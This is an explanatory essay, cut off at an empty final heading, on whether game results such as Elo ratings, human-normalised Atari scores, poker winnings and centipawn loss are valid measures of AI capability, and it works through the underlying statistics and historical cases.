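# Do game scores measure the AI capabilities that matter? Elo ratings, raw points and how to check them

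## What a game score is supposed to show

Games have been used to test artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began. Chess was the favourite for decades, followed by Go, poker and Atari video games, and people outside the field have often judged its progress by whether a machine could beat the human champion. Results are given as raw points or Elo ratings. Raw points are whatever the game awards, such as the total on an Atari screen, chips won at poker or levels completed. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is calculated from wins and losses, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result between them. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the match points, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

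People can agree on game results and still disagree widely about the progress they show. In January 2018, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued in *Singularity Skepticism 3* that computer chess had improved linearly over several decades, because Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line. Some of his readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality, and a 2017 essay had already interpreted game results as exponential improvement in raw performance. Felten also used the chess record to argue that exponential growth in the inputs to AI, such as computer speed, sometimes yields less than exponential growth in what AI can do.

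### Two inferences

A conclusion of that kind needs two inferences. The first is from the result to skill at the game, for example from a program's wins under certain conditions to roughly how good it is at chess. This inference fails when a program wins a card game through a lucky run of cards. The second is from skill at the game to what the reader cares about, which might be general reasoning or usefulness in an office. It fails for Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, because Stockfish can only play chess.

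Google drew both inferences within a paragraph in August 2025, when it launched Game Arena, a public platform on which AI models play strategic games against one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that games give a "clear, unambiguous signal of success" and also a "robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence". The same post grants that the chess engine Stockfish and the game-playing system AlphaZero would beat every leading language model. Together, these statements wrongly imply that Stockfish is a better general problem-solver than those models. It seems reasonable to restrict the inference to systems that weren't built for the game, since chess skill picked up from general training may well reflect something general. But the inference then depends on how a system acquired its skill, which the score doesn't record.

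Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with school and personality tests, and their terms are useful here. A proxy is something one measures in place of what one wants to know. A criterion is an outcome outside the test that one can use to check it. In the usual procedure, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe, the investigator gives people the test, separately measures the outcome for the same people, and computes the correlation. An employer can check an entrance test this way by comparing recruits' scores with their job performance a year later. Often, though, no single outcome is an adequate criterion, and intelligence is the standard example. Construct validity is the broader question of how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures.

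*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, asks whether a test covers the whole ability or only an easily measured part, whether its scores correlate with an outside criterion, and whether they correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones. Chess ratings easily pass as a measure of chess skill, because they can be checked against the results of further games. General intelligence has no such criterion, and a single game covers very little of it. *AI GameStore* (2026) tries to solve the coverage problem by using all the games people could conceivably devise as a proxy for general intelligence, on the ground that humans invent games to prepare for the challenges of a changing world. Even if that is why humans play, it doesn't show that a machine that plays well is ready for the same challenges, which would have to be tested separately.

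The measurement theorist Michael Kane breaks an assessment into four inferences, which the primer *Validation of educational assessments* sets out in order: from a performance to a score, from separate scores to a level of performance in the test setting, from the test setting to real life, and from real life to a decision. Games have an advantage in the first inference, because an examiner can give an essay the wrong mark, while checkmate leaves no doubt about the result. That advantage is gone by the third inference, where a chess rating is no better than an essay mark as evidence of real-life performance.

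Two well-supported inferences do not automatically combine into a third. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns about separate studies that seem connected because they use the same word. One study might show that a rating predicts wins in a strategy game, and another that strategic thinking predicts success in business. Unless both measured the same thing in the same sort of system, they share only the word "strategy". In a real case Reynolds cites, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented material) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

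### What a ranking can survive

When a score is only loosely connected to ability, it can show who is better without showing by how much. Suppose Ana gets 16 of 20 questions right on a mathematics test, including every question Ben got right, and Ben gets 8. Ana's score is twice Ben's. If the teacher adds twenty easy questions that both children answer correctly, the scores become 36 and 28, and Ana's is less than a third higher. If the teacher instead removes the eight original questions that both got right, the scores are 8 and 0, and the ratio is undefined. Ana comes first in all three versions, but the ratio changes with the teacher's choice of questions even though neither child has learned or forgotten anything.

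Suppose the score is *s* = *f*(*a*), where *a* is ability and *f* is any function that always rises. A higher score then means higher ability, but ratios of scores match ratios of ability only if *f* is a straight line through zero. It is hard to see how anyone would establish that for mathematics, let alone for intelligence. A commenter on the Princeton CITP post asked what it would even mean for someone to be 50% better at mathematics.

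Luck also affects real test scores, so the higher scorer is the abler pupil only more often than not. How often depends on the correlation between score and ability. If the two jointly follow bell curves with correlation *r*, the higher scorer of two pupils picked at random is also the abler one with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 75% for a correlation of 0.7. Now suppose that ability at mathematics also has a correlation of 0.7 with performance as an engineer. If the test carries no information about engineering except through mathematics, the correlation between test score and engineering performance is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability that the higher scorer is the better engineer is 66%. Someone who uses the test to pick the better engineer will still beat a coin toss, but can't tell from the score alone how much better that engineer will be.

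### Why researchers chose games

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives four reasons for starting with chess. The rules define exactly which moves are legal and what counts as winning. The problem is neither trivial nor hopeless. The game's discrete steps suit a digital computer. People generally think that skilful play requires thought, so a solution would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

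Shannon didn't say which of those it would be. He said he hoped chess would act as a "wedge" for more important problems, among them routing telephone calls, translating between languages and orchestrating a melody. That hope was about what researchers would learn by building a chess machine. It is easy to confuse with the separate question of whether the machine's results at chess measure its intelligence.

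Other reasons were practical. Games are fast, cheap and controlled, as *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) puts it, so a researcher can repeat a test as many times as needed for reliable statistics. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name, wrote in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989) that chess allows comparison with humans at every level of ability and experience. The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, adds that the chess world already had a notation that turned old games into data, a calendar of tournaments, and a rating system that let programs show measurable progress when other branches of AI had little to show. Many of the first computer scientists also liked chess, and one of IBM's early programmers had been a US Open champion. These reasons explain why chess got the attention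 that checkers and Go did not, but they are not evidence that chess measures intelligence.

Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, AI pioneers who built an early chess program, wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger quotes the line but credits it to a 1973 paper by Simon and William Chase.) But by Ensmenger's account, Newell and Simon thought it essential that the computer make good moves for the right reasons, and they valued computer chess as an attempt to simulate human thought.

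Chess programs came to beat the best human players without meeting the condition. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and is easy to keep in large numbers. McCarthy (1997) wrote *AI as Sport* just after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

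Early chess programs, like human players, picked out the promising moves and ignored the rest. Around 1969 programmers gave up this selection and let the computer examine every move. Play improved, because the early programs had sometimes ignored good moves and a chess position offers only about 40 legal moves. But McCarthy argued that harder problems would require the selection that programmers had given up. He asked his readers to imagine chess on a board of 8 squares by 32. Humans would play almost as well as before, because they think about the parts of a position somewhat separately, while the programs of 1997 would be unable to search deeply. A rating from ordinary chess would not show that difference. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that programmers could win only by using it better.

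Deep Blue really was as good at chess as its results suggested, so the complaint weakens only the inference from chess skill to wider abilities. Some people took an option Shannon had left open, which was to decide that chess doesn't require thought. Ensmenger quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had once believed that it did but changed his mind because of Deep Blue.

### Claims that a game result might support

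Someone may want to draw any of several conclusions from a game result, and evidence for one is often useless for another.

- A plays better than B. This needs enough games, against each other or against shared opponents, under conditions that favour neither side. Famous matches can fall short. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, so reversing one of its wins would have given Kasparov the match, and six games were too few to earn the machine an Elo rating.
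- A improved faster than B. Here the order of the players is no longer enough. The claim needs an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount of skill everywhere, and the lack of an agreed one is what divided Felten from his readers. It also needs to be clear what improved. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found one notable jump, in 2008, in the otherwise regular ratings of the best program on a Swedish list, and attributed part of it to new hardware in the contest.
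- A is more capable in general. For this, game scores would have to go with scores on quite different tasks, across many systems. Adding games helps with coverage. In February 2026 Game Arena took on poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, and Google DeepMind's Oran Kelly, in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, gave the reason: "Chess is a game of perfect information. The real world is not." A wider set of games is still a set of games, though, and the correlation with other tasks remains to be measured.
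- A will do useful work. The criterion is the work itself, done to a standard that someone would pay for. Even a perfectly reliable ranking falls short of this, because the better of two systems may still not be good enough to employ.
- A is more dangerous. Danger depends on particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, on what a system tends to do with them, and on who can use it and under what safeguards. A high score at Werewolf would show that a model can deceive other players when the rules call for deception. Whether it would deceive the person it works for is a question about its behaviour outside the game, and only tests outside the game can answer it.

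## How an Elo rating is computed and what its points mean

Elo ratings are based on an older model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. The model gives each player a positive number, the player's strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, A's expected score, or expected share of the points, is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and B's is *b*/(*a* + *b*). The ratio of the two, *a*/*b*, is A's winning odds. A player with strength 3 should take three points for every one that a player with strength 1 takes, which is 75% of the total.

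### From strengths to ratings

*Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, uses a baseball pitcher and batter to show why the odds of winning could be a ratio of strengths. Suppose a contest is a series of exchanges, and in each one A does well with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.6. If both do well or both do badly, the contest continues. Otherwise, the one who did well wins. In any exchange, A wins with probability 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 and B with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so A's odds are 2 to 1. If a player's strength is the probability of doing well divided by the probability of doing badly, A's strength is 0.75/0.25 = 3 and B's is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which gives the same 2 to 1 ratio. The example makes the model plausible, but it doesn't prove that one number per player is enough, and for some games it isn't.

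An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, stretched to a convenient size: *R* = 400 × log10(strength). A player's strength is therefore 10^(*R*/400). Putting that into *a*/(*a* + *b*), and dividing top and bottom by A's strength, gives the Elo formula:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

RA and RB are the two ratings, and only the difference between them matters. The 400 comes from the US Chess Federation, which already sorted its members into classes 200 points wide. Elo wanted a one-class advantage to give a score of about 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. He therefore let 200 points multiply the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.16, so that 400 points multiply them by ten.

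| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Winning odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 |

An expected score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. A player who scores 76% over 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48. The formula treats the two records alike.

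Players' actual scores differ slightly from the percentages the formula assigns. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) estimates that, in classical chess before the pandemic, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scored about 70% when their ratings averaged 2000. By the formula, 70% corresponds to a gap of about 150 points. The international chess federation, FIDE, doesn't use the exact formula. The table in its regulations (FIDE, 2023) gives 92% for a gap of 400 points, and for any gap above 735 it rounds the stronger player's expected score up to 100%.

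### Updating after each game

Chess federations update a player's rating as results come in. The new rating is *R* + *K*(*S* − *E*), where *R* is the current rating, *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score and *K* sets the size of the correction. If a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1800 and *K* = 20, the winner's expected score was 0.24, so the gain is 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points. A draw would have raised the player's rating by about 5 points, and a loss would have lowered it by about 5. If the ratings are right, these gains and losses cancel in the long run, because 24% of 15 is about the same as 76% of 5.

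*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same rule as a step of gradient descent. Each update changes the ratings to make the latest result more probable, and *K* is the step size. With a large *K*, ratings adjust quickly when a player improves, but they also shift more after lucky results. FIDE sets *K* at 40 for new players, 20 for most established players and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400.

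When both players have the same *K*, one gains what the other loses, so the total number of points in the pool stays constant. FIDE's *K* values differ between players, so the total can change. If the 1600 player in the example is a newcomer with *K* = 40, they gain 30 points for the win while the opponent loses only 15, which adds 15 points to the pool. The pool also loses points when players leave with more than they brought in. A federation's scale can therefore drift over the years even if nobody plays better or worse.

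### Fitting all the results at once

Ratings that change after each game depend on the order of the games. If two players start at 1500 with *K* = 20 and beat each other once, the winner of the second game finishes about one point ahead. This is because the winner of the first game was a slight favourite in the second, and so lost slightly more points than the first win had added. This makes some sense for humans, because recent games are better evidence of present skill. But a language model's skill doesn't change once its training stops. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which rates models on their answers in several languages, points out that the order of their contests therefore shouldn't matter.

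Researchers therefore usually rate a fixed set of AI systems by finding the ratings that make all the observed results, taken together, most probable. With these ratings, each system's total score equals the total that the formula predicts for the games it played. Suppose A took 30 of 40 points from B, and B took 10 of 11 from C, while A and C never met. Odds of 3 to 1 put A about 191 points above B, and odds of 10 to 1 put B 400 above C. The fit then predicts odds of 30 to 1 between A and C, a gap of 591 points. Such predictions are useful when there are hundreds of systems and not every pair can meet, but they depend entirely on the Elo formula. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that where skill isn't transitive, the final ratings depend on who plays whom.

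The plain Bradley-Terry model covers only wins and losses, not ties. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for both sides, just as a draw in chess gives each player half a point. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers vote on models' answers about scientific papers, does much the same and still calls the fitted numbers Elo ratings, as do many other leaderboards. The volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL, 2026) also rate chess programs this way. In February 2026 they computed one of their lists from 808,907 games between 562 programs in a single calculation.

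No finite rating fits a player who has won every game or lost every game. FIDE assigns a notional gap of 800 points to a perfect score, and it keeps each newcomer's first rating within bounds by adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. The problem arises in practice with language models, which can easily lose every game to a strong chess engine. A hundred straight losses make a gap of less than about 600 points unlikely, but the true gap could be 800 or 3,000.

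### How uncertain a rating is

If two programs play 100 games without draws and win 50 each, the score in a single game has a standard deviation of half a point, so the average over 100 games has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 9.8 percentage points of score. Dividing this margin by the slope of the Elo curve converts it into rating points. The slope is (ln 10/400) × *E* × (1 − *E*), which is 0.00144 per rating point at an even score, so the margin is 68 rating points either way. A 50–50 result over 100 games is therefore compatible with one program scoring nearly 60% in the long run.

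The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games. Halving it takes four times as many games, and getting it down to 10 points takes about 4,600. Draws narrow the margin because they make results less variable. If half of the 100 games are drawn and the players split the rest evenly, it falls to about 48 points. The margin is wider when the players are mismatched. A score of 90% over 100 decisive games fits any gap from roughly 290 to 550 points, so a tester can place a new system more precisely by choosing opponents close to its level.

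Published lists have margins of error about as large as this arithmetic predicts. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), the last list from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, put the engine Lc0 first with 3586 and Stockfish 16 second with 3582. The margin was about 30 points for Lc0 after 600 games and about 50 for Stockfish after 200, so a lead of four points is too small to show which engine is stronger. Larger samples don't always settle which engine ranks higher. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) rated the engine Reckless at 4101 and Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list, each with a margin of 8 or 9 points after about 6,000 games. On another of the group's lists, which used different starting positions, Stockfish was seven points ahead.

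When researchers fit ratings to all the results at once, they often estimate the margins of error by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of results at random from the old ones, allowing repeats, and refit the ratings. They do this a hundred or a thousand times to see how much the ratings vary. This measures the effect of luck in the games that were played, but it doesn't measure how the ratings would change with other opponents, a faster computer or a longer time limit.

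### No zero, and no meaning outside the pool

Adding 500 points to every rating on a list doesn't change the differences between ratings, so it doesn't change the predictions either. The scale has no true zero, and a player rated 2000 is not twice as good as one rated 1000. Similarly, multiplying all the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model by ten changes none of the odds. Whoever runs a list therefore has to choose its level. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one, set the level by rating a version of the model Mixtral at exactly 1,114. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reanalyses the site's votes with the same model set to 0, and the ranking is unaffected.

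A rating therefore describes a player's place within one pool of opponents. The University at Buffalo's *"Objective" Metrics and Elo Ratings* gives the example of a region where everyone's rating is 200 points too low compared with the rest of the world. As long as nobody there plays outsiders, the ratings still predict local results well, so local games can't reveal the error.

In an explanation kept in the archives of the Computer Chess Club, the Swedish association says that games between computers yield a rating valid only among those computers. It therefore used several hundred serious games against Swedish players to set the level of the whole list. This put the list on the Swedish scale, and the association estimated that American ratings were about 50 points higher for the same skill.

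A federation can also adjust its own rating scale. On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000, with the largest increases at the bottom, because ratings had become poor predictors of those players' results. A player rated 1500 moved to 1700 without playing a game. The adjustment also narrowed the gaps between players below 2000, so players rated 1500 and 1900 went from 400 points apart to 240.

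Lists also differ in their time limits and hardware, which makes their ratings harder to compare. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) records that the Swedish games were slow, with two hours for the first 40 moves and an hour for the next 20, and that by 2020 they ran on an eight-core processor. CCRL's testers use several time limits, some as short as two minutes plus a second per move, and scale them to a reference processor. Hardware alone can shift all the ratings on a list. When the Swedish testers brought in faster computers in 2008, the average program gained 120 points, according to a report that AI Impacts quotes. The top of the Swedish list also jumped by about that much more than lists whose hardware hadn't changed.

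So the 511-point difference between Stockfish 16's 3582 on the Swedish list and Stockfish 18's 4093 on a CCRL list doesn't measure progress. In the same month, Stockfish 18 was rated 264 points lower, at 3829, on another CCRL list, where it ranked ahead of Reckless. Both CCRL lists are for variants of chess with shuffled starting pieces, and the testers had recently restarted the one with the lower rating from scratch.

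Comparisons with people are even less reliable. The strongest engines are rated more than 800 points above the best humans. By the formula, a world champion would score about one point in a hundred games against them. The engines are certainly far stronger, but hardly any recent games connect the two pools, and the exact gap is extrapolated from games played decades ago against much weaker programs.

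### Improvement that everyone shares

If every player in a pool improves by the same amount, the amount cancels because (RA + *c*) − (RB + *c*) is still RA − RB. Expected and actual scores stay the same, so the improvement doesn't change the ratings. Something close to this may have happened in chess after Stockfish 12 came out in September 2020. It was the first Stockfish to evaluate positions with a neural network, and in games between engines it was about 130 points stronger than the previous version. It was also free and ran on an ordinary laptop. Players use engines to prepare, so many of them probably improved.

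Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for the improvement in 3.9 million tournament games played between 2015 and 2023. They compared the years before the pandemic with the period from September 2021, when regular play had resumed. The median rating barely changed, from 1951 to 1928, but the draw rate, which had been flat for five years, rose from about 24% to about 28% and stayed up. Strong players draw more often than weak ones. Before the pandemic, two players rated 1700 drew about 27% of their games, and two players rated 2300 drew 40%. From September 2021, players at a given rating had results like those of higher-rated players before the pandemic.

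Draws also increased by about four percentage points among pairs of players who met in both periods with the same colours, so a change in who played doesn't explain the rise. Individual ratings and ranks moved about as much as they had over similar lengths of time before the pandemic, so no players moved unusually far ahead of the others.

The results could change while the ratings stayed the same because the update formula uses only a player's score. If a player's draws rise by four percentage points, with two taken from wins and two from losses, the average score does not change. The actual shift was slightly less even. Stronger players lost a little of their advantage, about 10 to 30 rating points where the gap was 200, although the change was close to zero among pairs who met in both periods.

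Ben-Moshe and Genesove also estimate that a rating of 2000 after the pandemic corresponds to 2144 before it, and 1700 to 1906. They derive these figures from draw rates, which would also rise if players had merely become more cautious, so the figures are weaker evidence of better play than they seem. The data don't include the moves or show who used an engine, and the two economists acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better engines from other lasting changes in how people prepared and played. Draws are very rare in Go, so draw rates couldn't provide even this evidence there. Researchers instead used an engine to grade professionals' moves and found that the moves had improved once neural-network programs arrived.

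Rating lists for computer programs have an advantage over lists for human players because an old program can stay exactly as it was. Stockfish 11 plays no better today than it did in 2020, so on equal hardware a newer version's results against it measure a real gain, even if every current engine has made the same gain. This works only while games connect the new systems to the old ones, directly or through other systems. If a leaderboard for language models replaced all its entrants at once, the new ratings could look just like the old ones however much the models had improved.

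## How raw game points are recorded and compared across games

Unlike Elo ratings, raw points don't depend on a pool of players. A program can play without an opponent in *Breakout*, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A score of 400 means the same as it did ten years ago, provided the game and the test rules haven't changed. The scale also has a fixed zero, so it makes sense to say that one program scored twice as many points as another, though not that it plays twice as well. Other raw measures, such as levels completed or the number of actions a system takes in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, have the same advantages.

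However, test rules change more often than games do. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) points out that some researchers stopped each game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In an easy game such as *Atlantis*, a good program never dies, so it scores about six times as much under the longer limit. Several leading programs had nearly identical *Atlantis* scores because they had all played until time ran out. In *Asterix*, the score resets to zero at a million points, so a program that plays almost perfectly can finish on any score below a million, and a weaker program can get a higher score.

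### Atari scores as a percentage of human play

Adding up points from different games makes little sense. Sixty points is a good score in *Breakout*, but random button-pressing earns more than that in *Seaquest*. Researchers therefore convert each result to a human-normalised score, using a formula that *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) states as:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

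The three terms are the average scores of the program, of random play and of a chosen human, so random play comes out at 0% and the human at 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores for 26 games. In *Breakout* they are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, so a program that averages 59.3 gets 57.6/28.8, or 200%. In *Pong*, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, random play averages −20.7 and the human 14.6, so a program that wins as many points as it loses gets 59%. One percentage point equals about 0.3 game points in *Breakout* and nearly 700 in *Private Eye*.

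The human score in the formula usually comes from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind published the tester's scores in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They are a reasonable standard for competent play but far below the best human play. When Toromanoff and colleagues applied the same formula to world records for 58 of the games, the median was 4,400%.

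Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median score of about 200% when the tester's score was the 100% mark. When the record was the 100% mark instead, the same play gave a median of 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, removing the 30-minute limit on play raised its median only from 2.6% to 2.8%, even though records can take several hours to set. Both figures are below the original 4.2% because they had also tightened the training rules. Atari software responds identically to identical moves, so a program can memorise a winning sequence. One of the new rules spoils such sequences by making the software repeat the program's previous action a quarter of the time. The stricter rules lowered the median by nearly as much as Rainbow had gained over DQN, the program in the 2015 paper.

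In 2020 the program Agent57 beat the human tester in all 57 games of the standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that this was not superhuman play, partly because Agent57 did not beat the human record in every game and partly because a superhuman player should learn as fast as a person. Atari programs commonly train on 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play, and Agent57 needed tens of billions.

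### Choosing an average

Atari scores have no common ceiling, so one game can dominate an average. Suppose a program scores 50, 60, 70, 80 and 5,000% of the human level in five games. Its mean is 1,052%, more than ten times the human level, although the human beats it in four of the games. Its median is 70%, which describes the program better. But the median would still be 70% if the two lowest scores fell to zero, so it doesn't reflect bad failures in those games.

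In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend two other summaries. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. With five results, it drops one at each end. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from 100%. A score above 100% counts as no shortfall, so it can't make up for a poor score elsewhere.

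| Scores in five games | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 5,000% | 1,052% | 70% | 70% | 28% |
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 10,000% | 2,052% | 70% | 70% | 28% |
| 0, 0, 70, 80, 5,000% | 1,030% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

Two of the eight programs that Agarwal and colleagues compared on 55 games scored above 5,000% in *James Bond*. The programs' ranking depended on which summary statistic was used. Newer programs tended to have better medians and interquartile means, but some did worse on the optimality gap, which suggests that they had improved in games where they were already strong and got worse in games where they were below the human level.

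Luck in training is another problem, because the same program can learn well on one attempt and badly on the next. Most researchers trained a program only three to five times per game and published a single median. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five programs 100 times on 26 games, with about two hours of play per game. When they drew small samples from the results, the median varied enough to reverse some published comparisons. Even when each test used 100 training runs, two tests of the same program could produce medians 20% apart.

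Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing a margin of error, which researchers can estimate by bootstrapping the training runs within each game. Researchers also need far fewer runs to detect the same improvement with the interquartile mean than with the median. A margin of error can't correct for differences in how programs are scored, though. The program CURL seemed to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's developers had used the best scores it reached during training rather than its scores at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it did far better than CURL.

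### Atari testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the tester's scores from 2015, as *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for 26 games. Much of the research now limits how much a program may play, and the hardest games remain difficult under such limits. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested a program called Wayfarer on ten games that other researchers had chosen because progress in them had been slow. Wayfarer learns from one copy of the game at a time, for 200 million frames, while Agent57 learned from many copies in parallel.

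Wayfarer's mean was 54%, its interquartile mean 65% and its median 69%. The mean is lowest because a few very poor results pull it down. One was in *Pitfall!*, a jungle adventure in which neither Wayfarer nor any of the three programs it competed with scored above zero. A fifth of the way through training, Wayfarer had learned to cross a deadly pool, jump over holes and climb ladders, but the game gives no points for these skills, so the score doesn't reflect that progress.

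Others have started to test general-purpose AI models on Atari. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on 20 games. The game pauses until the model responds, so slow models aren't at a disadvantage. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models. None of the models tested was the newest by the time the results came out in November. Programs trained for a single game were available for 16 of the 20 games, and they came first in 14 of those.

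Fu and colleagues stop play after 30 seconds and restart the game if the model loses its last life sooner. Otherwise a cautious model would play for longer and have more chances to score. The fixed playing time makes the models' scores easier to compare with one another, but harder to compare with the full-game scores people have collected since 2013. The ranking uses each model's average place across the games rather than its points. A high ranking wouldn't show much about a model's wider abilities. *TextAtari* (2025), a similar test for language models, warns against reading Atari results as a general measure of what such models can do.

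### Poker winnings

Chips won at poker are also raw points, but they lack one advantage of Atari scores because another player has to lose them. In two-player Texas hold'em, one player must make a bet called the big blind before seeing any cards, and the other must bet half as much. The players swap these roles every hand. Researchers divide winnings by the big blind so that results at different stakes can be compared, and usually express them in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who always folds loses an average of 750 thousandths per hand, because the compulsory bets alternate between 1,000 and 500 thousandths.

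The best-known result is from January 2017, when Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading professionals for 20 days. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who developed Libratus, report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) that it won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. The big blind was $100, so it won $14.70 a hand, or about $1.77 million in chips in total.

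The match had to be long because luck decides most single hands. If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds, or 15,000 thousandths of a big blind, the average after 100 hands has a 95% margin of error of about 2,900 thousandths, twenty times Libratus's winning rate of 147. Reducing the margin to 100 takes about 86,000 hands. Over 120,000 hands it is about 85, so a lead of 147 is very unlikely to be luck.

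Organisers can remove some of the luck by dealing the same cards twice with the sides swapped. The Libratus match did this with pairs of professionals. Google's Game Arena also uses duplicated hands, but it still needs far more poker than chess. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of models play an average of 79 poker matches of 100 hands each and 12 games of chess. Poker accounted for 72.5% of the cost of running all ten of the platform's games.

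Libratus's 147 applies only to the four people it played. Weaker opponents might have lost more, and the figure doesn't measure the program's exploitability, which is how much it would lose to an opponent built specifically to beat it.

### Grading the moves in chess

Chess awards no points during play, but a strong engine can grade each move. Engines measure an advantage in pawns, and a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. If the best move would leave a player 0.50 pawns ahead and the move they choose leaves them 0.20 ahead, they have lost 30 centipawns. Average centipawn loss is the mean of these losses over all graded moves. A simpler measure is the percentage of moves that match the engine's first choice. Neither measure requires a pool of rated players.

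Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compares both measures with players' Elo ratings in his course notes *CSE702 Week 2+: Elo Ratings and Raw Metrics*. He caps the loss from any one blunder at four pawns. He also uses a version that adjusts the loss to the position, since a small slip matters less to a player who is already winning easily. At the September 2024 Chess Olympiad the adjusted loss fell in a nearly straight line as ratings rose:

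adjusted loss = 0.3549 − 0.0001114 × rating

This gives about 0.20 pawns per move for a player rated 1400 and 0.04 for one rated 2800. Agreement with the engine's first choice also rose in a straight line, reaching about 65% for the top group, whose average rating was 2770.

Measures like these can reveal faults in the ratings. For games from 2010 to 2019, Regan counted how often players chose one of the engine's top three moves without losing more than half a pawn. The results, plotted against ratings, formed a line with a bend near 2000. Raising the ratings below 2000 and moving them closer together, as FIDE later did, made the line almost straight. Move grades can also reveal an improvement that every player shares, as they did among Go professionals, if the same engine grades old and new games at the same settings.

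The measures work less well for the strongest programs. Regan's line reaches zero loss at a rating of about 3186, but he considers 3500 to 4000 a more reasonable range for perfect play. The line for first-choice agreement reaches 100% only above 5000. Regan notes in *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025) that major engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, so even an excellent program wouldn't match one engine's choices every time. He trusts his measurements up to about 3100, because the grading engine plays at roughly that level at the settings he uses. The measurements can tell human play from computer play in most cases, but they can't rank the best engines.

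A player can also get a good grade because the positions were easy. Regan compares this with a batter who plays in a small ballpark with the wind behind the ball. A quiet game where most good moves are obvious produces little centipawn loss, while a difficult opponent can force a better player into errors. Correcting for this requires a model of how hard each position is, and the measure then depends on the model's assumptions.

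### Combining unlike games

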